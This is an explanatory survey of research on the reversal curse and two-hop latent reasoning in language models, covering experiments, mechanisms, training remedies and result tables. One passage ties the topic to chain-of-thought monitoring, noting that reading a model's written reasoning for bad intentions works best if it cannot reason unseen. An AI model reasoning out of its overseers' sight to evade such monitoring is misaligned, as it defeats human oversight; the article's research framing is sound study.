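# Tool use and the limits of forward-pass reasoning in language models

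## What is in dispute, and what do the different tests measure?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a piece of text continues. In training it learns facts that it can later repeat without looking them up, but its recall has odd gaps. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A web search can close that gap. Microsoft's Bing, which joined a language model to a search engine, did somewhat better on such questions in 2023, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that year. So a model can fail a question from memory but answer it with a search tool, meaning any way of fetching text from outside the model and placing it in the prompt.

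Berglund and colleagues use the term "reversal curse" for a model's failure to answer questions that need "B is A" when it has learned only "A is B" from its training text. Models show a related weakness on two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught several models that a fictional character called Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recite either fact, but they failed to name the city where Russ's spouse was born when they had to answer immediately. They did well when they could write out the steps.

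Researchers agree on most of these observations but disagree about what they mean. Much of the disagreement depends on what a given test lets the model do before it answers, which in turn depends on how a model produces text.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) distinguish two main components: attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software picks one. This single run from input to next token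 is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers however hard the question is.

What each layer does depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. In pretraining, the main phase, an algorithm has the network predict each next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more likely. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Training "stores" a fact only by making the network likely to produce it after certain text. For example, Berglund and colleagues invented a composer, Uriah Hawthorne, and a work of his, *Abyssal Melodies*. After enough training on sentences that link the two, the network gives the title a high probability whenever the name and a phrase like "is the composer of" come before it.

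A model may therefore be able to recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because an update on "A is B" trains the network to predict B from A, but not A from B. Some training methods teach models to answer in both directions, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that even these models store the two directions separately in their weights.

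Balesni and colleagues draw on earlier work suggesting that a fact is stored mostly in the MLP layers of a few neighbouring blocks (a block is an attention layer together with an MLP layer). If so, the fixed order of the layers also matters. Suppose Russ's marriage is stored in the 20th block and Hay's birthplace in the 10th. By the time the forward pass identifies Hay as the spouse, it has already passed the block where it could have retrieved Hay's birthplace.

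Both steps can happen inside one pass when the layout is more favorable. In this process, called latent reasoning, the network combines information in its activations, the temporary values that its layers compute, without writing out the steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. As the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", internal features for Texas became active. When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step contributed to the answer.

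A model that writes more than one token gets more than one pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that after the model outputs a token, the whole text so far, including that token, becomes the input for the next pass. In chain of thought (CoT), the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and later passes can read them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare CoT to working memory and point out that in a transformer it is the only way a result from a late layer can get back to an early one. Once the model has written "Hay", the bridge entity (the unstated middle item of the question), the next pass can look up Hay's birthplace from the first layer onwards, just as if the user had typed the name.

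A search tool works the same way. The model writes a query, software runs it and adds the results to the prompt, and later forward passes process that text like the rest of the prompt. The weights do not change, so a model that has just found the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son on a web page is no better at recalling it in the next conversation.

### Four ways of putting the same question

Researchers can ask the same model the same question under quite different conditions. The table below applies four conditions, which cover most of those tried in the literature, to the two invented cases. In the closed-book conditions, the model can use only its stored facts. In these conditions, it has trained on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" in that order, and on the facts about Russ and Hay in separate documents.

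| Condition | Reversal: "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" | Two-hop: "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Closed-book, immediate answer | The model sees only the question, and its first words must be "Uriah Hawthorne". | The model sees only the question, and its first word must be "Showing". |
| (b) Closed-book with CoT | The model may first write whatever it can recall about the work or about composers. | The model may first write that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. |
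| (c) Facts in the prompt, immediate answer | The prompt contains the sentence about Hawthorne, name first. The model must answer at once. | The prompt contains both facts, usually among irrelevant ones. The model must answer at once. |
| (d) Search and CoT together | The model writes a query such as "Abyssal Melodies composer", reads the sentence that comes back, and answers. | The model looks up Russ's spouse, reads "Hay", looks up Hay's birthplace, and answers. |

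Condition (a) is the hardest to run properly, because the tester has to be sure both that the model knows the facts and that it answers without written reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tests each fact on its own first and leaves out any chain that contains a fact the model gets wrong. To prevent written reasoning, Balesni and colleagues instruct the model to answer directly, with no other text. Written reasoning is harder to prevent in some newer models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, could not switch off reasoning in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so he wrote the opening of its reply himself and marked as wrong any response that included reasoning. He also tried adding filler tokens after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. These give the network more positions to compute over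 but contain no reasoning, so the results still belong under condition (a), although the answers are slightly less immediate.

The choice of facts also matters. If a tester asks a model for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, that question and its answer may have appeared in the training text, in which case a correct reply would be evidence of recall rather than of combining facts. Greenblatt tries to avoid this by pairing real facts that are unlikely to appear together, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Balesni and colleagues use invented facts, which rule out memorised answers, but these normally enter the model through fine-tuning and may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining.

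Comparing (a) with (b) isolates the effect of writing, which differs between the two examples. In the two-hop case, the model can recall each fact in the direction in which it learned it, and only needed somewhere to write "Hay". In the reversal case, there is no obvious step to write down, so more writing doesn't help unless Hawthorne's name turns up some other way, perhaps in a list of guesses that the model then checks one by one.

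Tests (a) and (c) both forbid written steps but differ in where the facts are. Good versions of (c) prevent the model from just copying the nearest plausible name. Balesni and colleagues shuffle the two relevant facts among facts about ten other fictional couples. Detkov and colleagues give real entities invented names and add sixteen decoy chains built from the same kinds of relation. If a model does well on (c) and badly on (a), it can carry out the reversal or the chaining in a forward pass, and its trouble is with facts in the weights.

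Condition (d) is the closest to how people now use these systems, but it is the least informative about causes. It supplies the facts and also lets the model write out steps, so a correct answer could be due to either. The retrieved page may also state the answer in the form the question needs ("Tom Cruise, son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer"), in which case the model doesn't have to reverse anything. However, (d) requires the model to decide what to search for and recognise the right result, which (c) does not.

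### Three readings of the same failures

In 2023 Marcus argued that the failures expose a deep deficit. He tied the reversal result to his own 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* and to a 1988 paper by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand how a relates to b can also understand how b relates to a. He argued that current neural networks lack explicit variables and operations over them, and so cannot reliably extend a universal rule beyond their training examples. He accepted that models succeed when the fact is in the prompt, but replied that nobody should have to ask in that special way and that a computer should make the best use of the information it has. He also doubted that Bing's advantage would carry over to made-up facts.

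More recent work gives this reading some technical support. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* conjectures that reversal fails because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently across contexts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that nearly all the models in a large set trained from scratch failed at arguably the simplest possible two-hop question, with the first signs of success only at eight billion weights. Condition (c) is a problem for this reading, because a network that reverses a sentence in its prompt can evidently compute the relation, so it lacks something other than the concept of symmetry.

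Others think these failures are mostly an artefact of the tests. Some doubt that they matter in practice. In the discussion under the forum post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, one of the paper's authors remarked that many facts appear in both orders in training text, so the curse is probably not a big deal in practice. A commenter there began to doubt that it was a problem at all after reading that training on reversed text largely removes the effect. Another objected that adding reversed text sidesteps the interesting question of why learning one order fails to teach the other. A second argument concerns method. Balesni and colleagues found that models which could not chain two fine-tuned facts could sometimes chain a fine-tuned fact with one from pretraining, and they warn that artificial set-ups can produce "spurious failures". They warn just as firmly of spurious successes,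 so their paper does not support dismissing all closed-book results. The Tom Cruise example is also hard to attribute to fine-tuning, since GPT-4 learned those facts in its ordinary training, although Berglund and colleagues call that experiment tentative because they could not inspect the training data.

The remaining interpretation is that the limit is real but applies only to looking things up in the weights. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) offers this as a hypothesis about reversal, and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports it with controlled experiments that trace the failure to the left-to-right order of training, with the models' grasp of inverse relations intact. For two-hop questions, the suspected cause is the form in which the network represents the bridge entity. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang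 and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers whose lower layers found the bridge entity correctly, but whose upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output and could not use the entity to look up a further fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to give, whereas the second hop needs it as an entity to reason from.

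This last reading fits the contrast between (a) and (c) most easily, but it is less clear how reassuring it is. A fault in look-up is narrow only if models seldom depend on look-up, and a model with a search tool still relies on its weights to notice that there is something worth searching for. The first two sides can both challenge the reading on this point. One can cite cases where a model does not recognize that it should search, and the other can point out that agents (models that run in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done) need not answer from memory at all.

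Forecasters care because they have to judge whether such a limit will persist. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would go on struggling to combine facts without chain of thought, and Greenblatt recounts that Gao turned the prediction into a public forecasting question with a 2026 deadline. Safety researchers care because reading a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions works best if the model cannot do difficult reasoning without writing it down. For this reason, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want developers to track how much unwritten step-by-step computation their models' designs allow.

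## Why can a model that learned "A is B" fail to recall "B is A"?

The reversal curse is the simpler of the two failures because it involves only one fact. To study it, Berglund and colleagues needed facts that appeared in only one order in a model's training text. Outsiders cannot inspect the training text of commercial models, so the researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities and paired each with a made-up description. Thirty facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*") and thirty others put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact came in thirty paraphrases. The team fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these documents and then asked questions in wordings absent from the training set.

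The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did well when the question kept the trained order. After training on description-first sentences, it named the right person 96.7% of the time. After training on name-first sentences, it gave the exact description only 50% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. When the order was switched, these scores fell to 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1 failed in the same way, and neither a dataset about ten times larger nor different training settings helped. The problem also affects instructions. Llama-1 models trained on instructions of the form "answer this question with that answer" followed them more than 80% of the time, but models trained on "give that answer when you see this question" did so less than 7% of the time.

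GPT-3 could reverse the statement when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested four sizes of the model in both directions, and it reversed the statement every time in seven of the eight tests and 96.7% of the time in the eighth.

### The right name is no likelier than a wrong one

A model that scores zero may still have partly learned the fact. The model gives only its most probable answer in this kind of test, so the correct name might be the second most probable, or the wording of the question might suit the model badly. For each name-first fact, Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the model ten prompts containing the description and compared the average log-probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong one.

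If fine-tuning had stored the reverse link and the prompts had only elicited it poorly, the correct name should still have been somewhat more probable than the wrong one. The team compared the two probabilities in twelve fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, and found no significant difference in any of them. In eleven, the correct name was slightly less probable. Better wording can turn a weak association into a right answer, but here there was no association to elicit, at least when the prompt contained only the description and no names.

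The celebrity test on GPT-4 is weaker evidence. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for the child of each parent in those pairs, and GPT-4 succeeded 33% of the time. This exaggerates the gap between the two directions, because they kept only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, where its success rate on those pairs is therefore 100%. The 33% also counts a question as answered if any of ten attempts was right. A note to one of the paper's charts gives 28% instead, which is probably the average over single attempts.

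GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. The team checked this by testing Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

### What next-token training rewards

The usual explanation is that a network learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. From "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", it learns to predict the title from the name. It also learns to predict "Uriah", but at the start of the document, before any mention of the music, so that update makes the name a little more likely in general. Answering the reverse question requires predicting "Uriah Hawthorne" from text that mentions *Abyssal Melodies*, and this sentence never trains the network to do that.

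Berglund and colleagues call the gradient update "myopic". It may add information about Hawthorne's work to the network's representation of Hawthorne, but nothing makes it add information about Hawthorne to the representation of the work.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, state the same point in terms of probability. For a text made of A followed by B, the chance of the whole text can be split up, or factorized, in two ways:

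$$p(A, B) = p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$$

Next-token training on "A is B" raises the model's estimates of $p(A)$ and $p(B \mid A)$, but it need not raise $p(A \mid B)$, even though $p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$ in any joint distribution. A language model doesn't hold a table of joint probabilities from which it could work out the other terms. It maps a text to a prediction of the next token, and a text that starts with B is a different input from one that starts with A. Training doesn't push the predictions for these two inputs to agree.

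On this view, reversal is one case of a broader problem. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database of footballers in which each name comes before the player's statistics. A model could memorise every entry and still invent names when asked for players of a certain nationality or position, because it never had to predict a name from those attributes.

Models fail at the reversal because of word order, not because they don't understand that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tested this by training models from scratch on sentences such as "A is the father of B". Under the right training conditions, the models answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time, even for families where the training text never used the word "son". That question needs the inverse relation but keeps A before B. The models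 did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the relation they were trained on but puts B first.

### Why the reverse weights stay at zero

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked out mathematically what happens to the weights of a one-layer transformer whose input is always a person followed by a relation, such as "Alice, husband". They fixed the attention so that the person and the relation count equally. Everything the network learns is then in one matrix, where each entry is how strongly a particular input raises the score of a particular output.

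Suppose the training data pairs wives with their husbands, always in the order "Alice's husband is Bob". Of the matrix's four blocks, the one that maps wives to husbands has to store the trained facts. Completing "Bob's wife is" would need the block that maps husbands to wives.

Many matrices would fit the training data, and gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, determines which one the model learns. In this set-up, with small steps, it is known to head towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) that still separates right answers from wrong ones. The training facts don't constrain the second block, which maps husbands to wives, and any nonzero number in it would increase the norm, so the block stays at zero. Every wife therefore gets the same score when the input is "Bob, wife". This matches the GPT-3 result, where the correct name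 was no likelier than a random one.

Ma and colleagues then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call the identity bridge. They prove that the small network learns the reverse when these sentences are added, even though they contain no information about who is married to whom.

A stripped-down case with a single couple shows why. Let the columns stand for Alice and Bob as inputs and the rows for Alice and Bob as outputs, and let $x$ be the reverse link from Bob to Alice. Without and with the extra sentences, the matrix looks roughly like this:

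$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix equals the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. For the left matrix this is $(1+|x|)^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. For the right matrix it is $4 + (1-x)^2$ when $x$ is at most 1, and it grows beyond that, so the minimum is at $x = 1$. The extra sentences put ones on the diagonal, and filling in the reverse link then gives the matrix its smallest nuclear norm.

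Among other assumptions, the proof represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the network doesn't have to learn the inverse relation. It still fails without the bridge, which is further evidence that understanding the relation isn't the bottleneck. In a real model, the trick works only in part. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights on 100 random couples, and it answered about half of the reverse questions, against almost none with the ordinary data. The plain sentences above did not work at all, so the researchers had to rephrase the one about Alice as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat the original facts several times. Accuracy also fell with the length of the names, from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token ones, and the model sometimes took a shortcut and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

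The effect of name length agrees with *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, which reports that standard transformers learn reversal if each person is a single symbol and the training data includes many other pairs in both orders. Its models had one to eighteen layers, and their mean reciprocal rank (a score that is 1 if the right answer always comes first) ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. One suggested cause of the failure is that people's names share tokens, so an update about one John Smith also changes what the network stores about other Johns and other Smiths. Transformers can therefore represent facts in both directions, and the failure comes from ordinary training on ordinary text.

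### Multiple-choice tests give a different picture

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned six open chat models on the same invented celebrities and added a multiple-choice test. Models trained on name-first sentences were right at most 4% of the time when given a description and asked an open question about whose it was. When the question listed four names, the same models picked the right one between 65% and 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

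Models can probably pick out the name because the options let them work in the direction they trained on. Once "Daphne Barrington" is on the page, a model can go from her name to her description and check whether the description matches. Its success therefore need not contradict the probability test, which suggested that it had learned nothing about the reverse. Lin and colleagues found support for this explanation when they told models to write down the relevant fact before choosing. Most of the facts the models wrote began with a name, even when the question started from a description.

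In the other half of their experiment, models trained on description-first sentences could produce the name 85% to 94% of the time in answer to open-ended questions, but chose at close to chance from four options. They still seem to have started from the names, and they could recall nothing from them. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of training this habit away and had little success.

Their results narrow the claim that Berglund and colleagues can make. A name-first fact can help a model answer reverse questions if something else supplies the name, but the model cannot get from the description to the name unaided. Multiple-choice benchmarks will therefore tend to miss the reversal curse altogether, because the options include the name.

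### Training methods that reduce it

The most direct remedy is to train the model on both orders. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, the training text gave people's jobs both ways ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. Reversing text automatically is harder. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on each sequence and on the same sequence with its tokens reversed, but it still scored 0% on backward questions because names of several tokens came out back to front. Keeping each name intact solved the task. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) found that reversing word by word was enough for short names, but longer ones had to stay whole. Standard training failed completely on the paper's simplest symbolic version of the task, and the researchers concluded that making models larger was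 unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

A model can also write the extra training text itself. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning on facts with placing the facts in the prompt, and found that models reversed the facts better when given them in the prompt, even for nonsense words. Since models reason well about text in their prompt, the researchers had them draw inferences from the training documents and added those inferences to the fine-tuning set, which worked better still.

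Other methods change what the network predicts. Masked training hides parts of the text and has the network fill them in, so it sometimes has to produce A from "… is B". Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two forms of masked training with next-token training. Next-token training left models near zero on the reverse of facts they had trained on in only one order. With masked training, BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% on the invented celebrities. Gemma 3, a recent left-to-right model from Google with four billion weights, reached 45.0% when each training example showed the sentence with a gap and then the full sentence.

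They also tested which part of the masking mattered. When they never hid the first entity, so that the network never had to predict it, reversal accuracy dropped to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. Masked training therefore seems to work because it makes the network predict the first entity, as expected from the explanation based on next-token training.

Coda-Forno and colleagues searched the activations of models trained like this for a single record of each fact that could be read from either end, and did not find one. The network's internal state when completing "A is …" was about as far from its state when completing the reverse as from its state for other facts. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse. For Gemma, the classifier could not tell this difference from the one between two unrelated facts, and for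 BERT, it confused it with the one between two facts about the same entity. The models seem to store the two directions as separate entries, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible.

Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order, suffer much less from the reversal curse. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that masking, the usual explanation, accounts for only half of this. Masking teaches the network to fill the gap in "[blank] is B", whereas the reverse question has the form "B is [blank]". They show that in a one-layer model, the evidence B gives for A is the product of a stored weight from B to A, which does not depend on word positions, and the blank's attention to B, which does. Training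 on the first form strengthens the stored weight, which the model can then use for the second form. This weight is the same link that stays at zero in Ma and colleagues' network. Masked training fills it in as a separate number, which would leave two entries per fact, much as Coda-Forno and colleagues observed.

### How much of the curse is left in current models?

The failure could still be an artefact of the experiments, because real facts tend to occur in both orders in the training text and fine-tuning may behave differently from pretraining.

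The second objection does not hold up well. Kitouni and colleagues trained models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 fictional people. Models trained to predict the next token could always give the birth date for a name but never the name for a birth date. Berglund and colleagues cite a study by Roger Grosse and others, which estimated how much individual training documents influence a pretrained model's answers. Documents that presented the two items in the same order as the question had far more influence than documents with the opposite order. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) gives a theoretical analysis of next-token training in a simple transformer, where the curse appears without a separate fine-tuning phase.

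The first objection is stronger. Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, on Wikipedia passages, and its accuracy on reverse questions stayed about the same. It could probably answer some of them because it had already seen text in the other order in pretraining. Poems are a good contrast, because people seldom quote their lines backwards. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the one before. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, did much worse on the line before, while a far smaller diffusion model did almost equally well on both. People also find it harder to recite a poem backwards, so the test is weak evidence about logic, but it does show that the asymmetry persists after ordinary pretraining when the text appears in only one order.

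Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on newer systems in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the entity that appears later in the article, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. To check that a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question there. They compared the two directions only on facts that passed this check.

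| Model | Material | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights (Berglund and colleagues) | Invented facts, description first, from fine-tuning | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B (Kitouni and colleagues) | Wikipedia passages, from fine-tuning | 21% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o (*Large Language Diffusion Models*) | Neighbouring lines of Chinese poems, from ordinary training | 82.7% | 34.3% |
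| GPT-5 (Calderon and colleagues) | Wikipedia facts, from ordinary training, answered without reasoning | 82.9% | 74% |

The rows use different questions and scoring, so they don't form a trend over time, but they do suggest that the gap depends heavily on the material. Twelve of the thirteen models in the Wikipedia test (all but Gemini 2.5 Flash) recalled less in the reverse direction, though the gap was far smaller than for invented facts. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from nine points to two. Multiple-choice questions were no harder in reverse for any of the models, which repeats the finding of Lin and colleagues on a much larger scale. This suggests that written reasoning might help by letting a model list candidate names and check each one in the direction it learned, though Calderon and colleagues favour the more general explanation that reasoning makes stored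 facts easier to recall.

Their test cannot show that newer models have learned to reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. Other pages may state the same fact in the opposite order from the Wikipedia article, so many of the "reverse" questions probably match some text that the model has read. Rare facts are less likely to appear in both orders, and the models do recall them less well. Answering directly, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most visited fifth of pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth. Word order may account for part of that difference, but rare facts could also be harder to recall for other reasons.

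The original result still holds in experiments where researchers control the training text. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, both much newer than GPT-3, scored close to zero on the reverse order after next-token fine-tuning on one order. These are small models, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment on a leading model of 2026, or a comparison of direct and reverse recall for the models that came after GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

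## Can a model combine two stored facts without writing the steps down?

A model may recall both facts needed to answer a two-hop question and still fail to combine them, even though neither fact has to be reversed. In 2023 Ofir Press and others named this shortfall the compositionality gap, which they defined as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer both underlying questions. They found a sizeable gap in several models. Later researchers have mostly studied whether models that answer correctly really combine the facts, and whether models that fail would also fail outside the laboratory.

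### Why the order of the layers matters

A single forward pass can chain two facts only if the network stores the first in earlier layers than the second. If training scattered facts over the layers at random, they would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues therefore predict that if layer order were the only obstacle, models would correctly answer about 50% of two-hop questions, and probably more, since a network may store some facts in several places.

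Layer order seems to cause some failures in real models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Eden Biran and others, who found that early layers worked out the bridge entity and later layers looked up the second fact. Biran's team copied activations from a late layer back into an early one and let the pass continue from there, which gave the network another chance at the second look-up. This corrected up to 66% of the models' wrong answers. In those cases the network had apparently found the bridge entity too late to use it.

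### Right answers that need no chaining

Tests on real facts are hard to interpret, because a model can answer many two-hop questions without taking two steps. In 2024 Sohee Yang and others studied prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found good evidence that models internally identified the singer, and weaker evidence that the models then used that to find his mother. But biographies of the singer, Stevie Wonder, mention both the song and his mother, so a model could link the two directly.

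In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and the same colleagues then built SOCRATES, a set of questions meant to rule out such shortcuts. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model should get from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States. It could also answer correctly because it has often read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same texts, or because "United States" is a good guess for any question about a country. They dropped every question whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training, and removed cases that a model could get right by guessing.

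On the remaining questions, the best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. So models could chain some facts without a shortcut, but their success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. One plausible reason is that text more often goes from a country's name to its capital or president than from a bare year to one particular fact.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found what look like signs of association inside the network. They used real-world questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, keeping those that two mid-sized open models answered correctly. To see what an activation encoded, they copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to put its content into words. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable in earlier layers than the answer, as chaining requires. In four-hop questions,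 the order could flip. In the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at about layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the starting name between layers 5 and 6.

A network that works through a chain of facts in order cannot reach the last fact before the first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers recall a broad range of related entities, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in the upper layers then selects among them. They call the early recall "intuition-like" and find that it matters more in weaker models and on longer questions.

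In their data, the small Llama 3 answered 275 of the 672 four-hop questions whose individual facts it knew, or 41%. Even much larger models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions in a test that Greenblatt designed to make associations unlikely. Much of the success on MQuAKE is therefore probably spurious, meaning that the model gets the right answer without doing the reasoning the question is supposed to test.

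### Facts that no training text contains

Balesni and colleagues ruled out association by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 chains like the one from Russ to Hay to Showing. To teach the models to chain facts, they trained them on the single facts from 450 of these chains and on two-hop questions whose answers only sometimes included the steps. For the other 243, the models trained only on the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With thirty paraphrases of each question, the training set had 68,580 question-answer pairs.

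The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two open models with seven and eight billion weights. All four learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the probability of the right answer. Throughout training, it was no higher than that of an answer taken at random from another question. As with the reversed celebrity facts, the models had not partly learned the combination.

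Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways of fixing this inside Llama 3. The first tested the layer-order explanation by controlling where the network stored each fact. They trained only the first twelve or so layers on the marriages, then only the next twelve on the birthplaces, and finally all layers on two-hop questions. The probability of the right answer rose slightly but stayed close to chance. The procedure also somewhat damaged recall of the single facts, which makes the test imperfect, but wrong layer order was evidently not the whole problem.

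In the other attempt, Balesni and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for having "Hay" in its activations, in the tenth of its 32 blocks, as it finished reading "Russ's spouse". The network learned to do this for the chains it trained on, but not for new ones. The researchers also note a weakness in the design, which is that the extra term rewarded the network for finding Hay but not for using Hay to look up anything else.

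Two-hop accuracy without CoT did rise above zero when both facts of a chain appeared in the same fine-tuning document. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network then learned to predict Showing directly from Russ because the two names occurred together, in which case it may not have chained the facts. Llama 3 also scored above zero when both facts were in the prompt, where attention can read both at once without looking them up in the weights.

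The most informative success came from mixing invented and real facts. The researchers made 17 sets of facts that tied fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 on one set at a time and asked, for example, in which year her favorite language came out. To answer, the model had to recall the invented fact and combine it with one from pretraining. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered the combined questions correctly about 20% of the time. No training text connected Nadia with Scala's release year, so this is strong evidence of latent reasoning. But the model would have scored around 65% if it had always combined the facts when it knew both, so it did this in perhaps only a third of the cases where it could have.

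These results changed how the researchers presented their work. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) claimed in the subtitle of *The Two-Hop Curse* that models trained on the two facts of a chain fail to learn the combination. In the latest revision, posted in November 2025 under a new title, Balesni and colleagues described models as "undeniably capable" of two-hop latent reasoning. They still report a score of zero on wholly invented chains, but now say this may be a spurious failure caused by the artificial set-up.

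### An entity the network can output but not use

Balesni and colleagues had suggested that models struggle with two-hop questions because the bridge entity has to play two roles, which may explain why a real second fact makes such a difference. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to start from "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question uses the output of one look-up as the input to the next, but the network's internal form of "Hay" may suit only one of these uses.

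Zhang and colleagues examined this in August 2026 with an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on symbols. Their invented world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. They trained the network on all of these facts and on about 274,000 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, so it never saw the other 5% as part of a chain. They then tested it on four kinds of new two-hop questions.

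| Fact needed for the first step | Fact needed for the second step | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Also seen in chains | Also seen in chains | Perfect, after long training |
| Seen only alone | Also seen in chains | Mostly learned, but later |
| Also seen in chains | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

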